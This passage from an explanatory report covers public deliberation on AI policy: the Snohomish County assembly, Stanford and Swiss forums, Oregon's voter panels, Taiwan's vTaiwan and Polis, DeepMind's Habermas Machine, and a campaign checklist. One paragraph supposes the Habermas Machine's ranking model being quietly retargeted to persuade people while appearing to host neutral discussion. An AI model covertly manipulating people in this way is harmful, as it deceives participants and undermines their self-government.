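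In spring 2026, Snohomish County, near Seattle, held an assembly on the county's own use of AI. According to Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government*, the organizers mailed 15,000 invitations, and members met for about 40 hours. The National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI* reports 40 members, but KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026) reports 29, each paid $500.

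The group passed 35 recommendations with at least 80% support. One would require county staff to disclose when they use AI to answer residents' emails, and another would create an independent oversight board. Some members changed their minds, including Hillary Moralez, who had hoped to stop the county from using AI altogether but came to see how it could help with translation.

With so few members, one person can decide an outcome. A proposal that the county should not use AI to replace whole departments failed with 79% support. If all 29 members voted, that was 23 votes, one short of the 24 needed.

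The agenda caused more trouble. Jessica Rhodes, another member, told KNKX that facilitators had been "very dismissive" of concerns about data centers' effect on the environment. The organizers answered that they had to focus on what the county directly controls. Rhodes and a few others wrote their own recommendations, which the organizers eventually included as an appendix. But the county evidently had some control over data centers. In June, before the assembly presented its report, the county council imposed an emergency pause on them for at least six months, as Richmond (2026) reported in *Snohomish County Council approves emergency data center moratorium*.

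The council had agreed beforehand to respond to the assembly. According to Richmond's *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly’s work on AI* (2026), it received the 35 recommendations in July, but that does not mean it adopted them.

Other forums on AI have been larger or have included a comparison group. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an October 2025 poll in which 202 people from across the US and 52 from Colorado discussed Colorado's AI law and were compared with control groups of 273 and 67. In another controlled deliberation, summarized on Stanford CDDRL's *Science and Technology* page, participants became more supportive of using AI in decision-making after learning about specific uses. In French-speaking Switzerland, organizers surveyed 734 residents and brought together 40 randomly chosen people, who wrote 20 proposals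 on privacy, transparency and human control (EPFL AI Center's *Citizen's Assembly on AI*). The proposals are non-binding guidance for policymakers.

Even careful moderators influence a discussion. South Korea's 2026 Climate Citizens' Assembly discussed data centers, and its moderator asked citizens to lean neither optimistic nor pessimistic. But Korea Climate Assembly Wiki's *AI and Data Centers* (2026) also records the moderator's premise that the outcome is "a governance choice, not a technological inevitability." This neutral-sounding premise contradicts a common argument for building quickly. Having both campaigns approve the briefing materials and speaker list would reduce this problem.

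A harder objection is that an assembly is too small to measure public opinion. A random sample of 40 people has a margin of error of about 15 points either way, and even a sample of 202 has a margin of about 7. After three weekends of study, members also no longer think like the people they are supposed to represent.

Oregon has combined small panels with a large vote. Starting in 2010, panels of about two dozen randomly chosen voters spent several days questioning both sides of some ballot measures. Each panel wrote a short statement of the main facts and arguments, which the state printed in its voter pamphlet. The panel doesn't decide the measure, so its small size matters less. The invented county could do the same before its moratorium vote.

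### Taiwan's consultations

Taiwan has done more than most countries to connect such forums to law. In 2015 a volunteer-run process, vTaiwan, asked the public how to regulate Uber. It used Polis, software on which people post short statements and vote on each other's. Polis groups people who vote alike and highlights statements that win support across the groups, rather than slogans popular with only one side. In 2016 the government adopted rules that followed several points of agreement, including insurance for passengers.

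Anyone could join the Uber discussion, so an organized group could try to pack it. In March 2024, Taiwan's digital ministry instead sent texts to 200,000 random phone numbers and selected about 450 people for online discussions of AI-generated scams and false information. Most supported stricter duties for platforms, such as verifying who pays for ads. A law passed that July included such a duty. The government was already under pressure over scam ads, so the forum may only have sped up or shaped a law that was coming anyway.

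### AI as a mediator

AI can also help people write down what they agree on. In 2024, a Google DeepMind team led by Michael Henry Tessler described a system for this in *Science*, the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Each member of a small group writes an opinion. A language model drafts several group statements, and a second model predicts how each member would rank them. The system picks the likely favorite, the members criticize it, and the first model revises it.

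More than 5,000 people in Britain took part in the experiments. They preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and agreement within groups rose by about 8 points. According to Civic Tech Field Guide's *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, the final statements still represented minority views. No government decision depended on these research experiments.

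The second model works much like the reward model in Hackenburg and colleagues' study, except that it predicts agreement instead of persuasion. If an organizer quietly switched the goal to persuasion, the system would be persuading people while still looking like a discussion. The system also doesn't check facts, so a group can agree on something false.

Summerfield and colleagues describe a method that produces several statements to represent the range of opinion, which makes a forced consensus less likely. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, argues that democratic institutions can't yet govern AI-assisted deliberation properly. Survey research suggests that people are less willing to join a discussion if AI helps run it, so those most worried about AI might stay away from a forum about it.

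### A checklist for the county campaign

The table asks the same questions of both versions of the invented campaign, using its earlier examples.

| Question | Build-out version | Moratorium version |
|---|---|---|
| Can residents see who is paying? | The developer signs its ads and doesn't pose as a residents' group | The association names its large donors, including any rival developer |
| Can everyone see every version? | Workers and neighbors can read what the other group was promised | Businesses and environmentalists can read each other's leaflets |
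| Why did this person get this message? | Because they live near the site, not because software labeled them worried about work | Because they have electric heating, not because software labeled them afraid |
| Does the typical figure appear beside the striking one? | Hundreds of electricians for two years, then very few | $6 a month beside the story of the $90 increase |
| If there is a chatbot, does it state its aim first, and can auditors test it? | Yes, including any assistant made by a company that wants to build | Yes, including any assistant made by a company that favors regulation |
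| Do opponents have time to reply? | No new claims about jobs in the last week | No new claims about wells in the last week |

A county government should also publish the same figures for both sides and pay for a panel like Oregon's, whichever result its officials want.

If the invented campaign sent each resident the message chosen for their fears, both versions would fail the third question. If each leaflet went only to its own audience, they would fail the second too. The campaign could fix both problems by dropping the emotional labels and publishing all the leaflets, and it could still test its 20 messages on volunteers.
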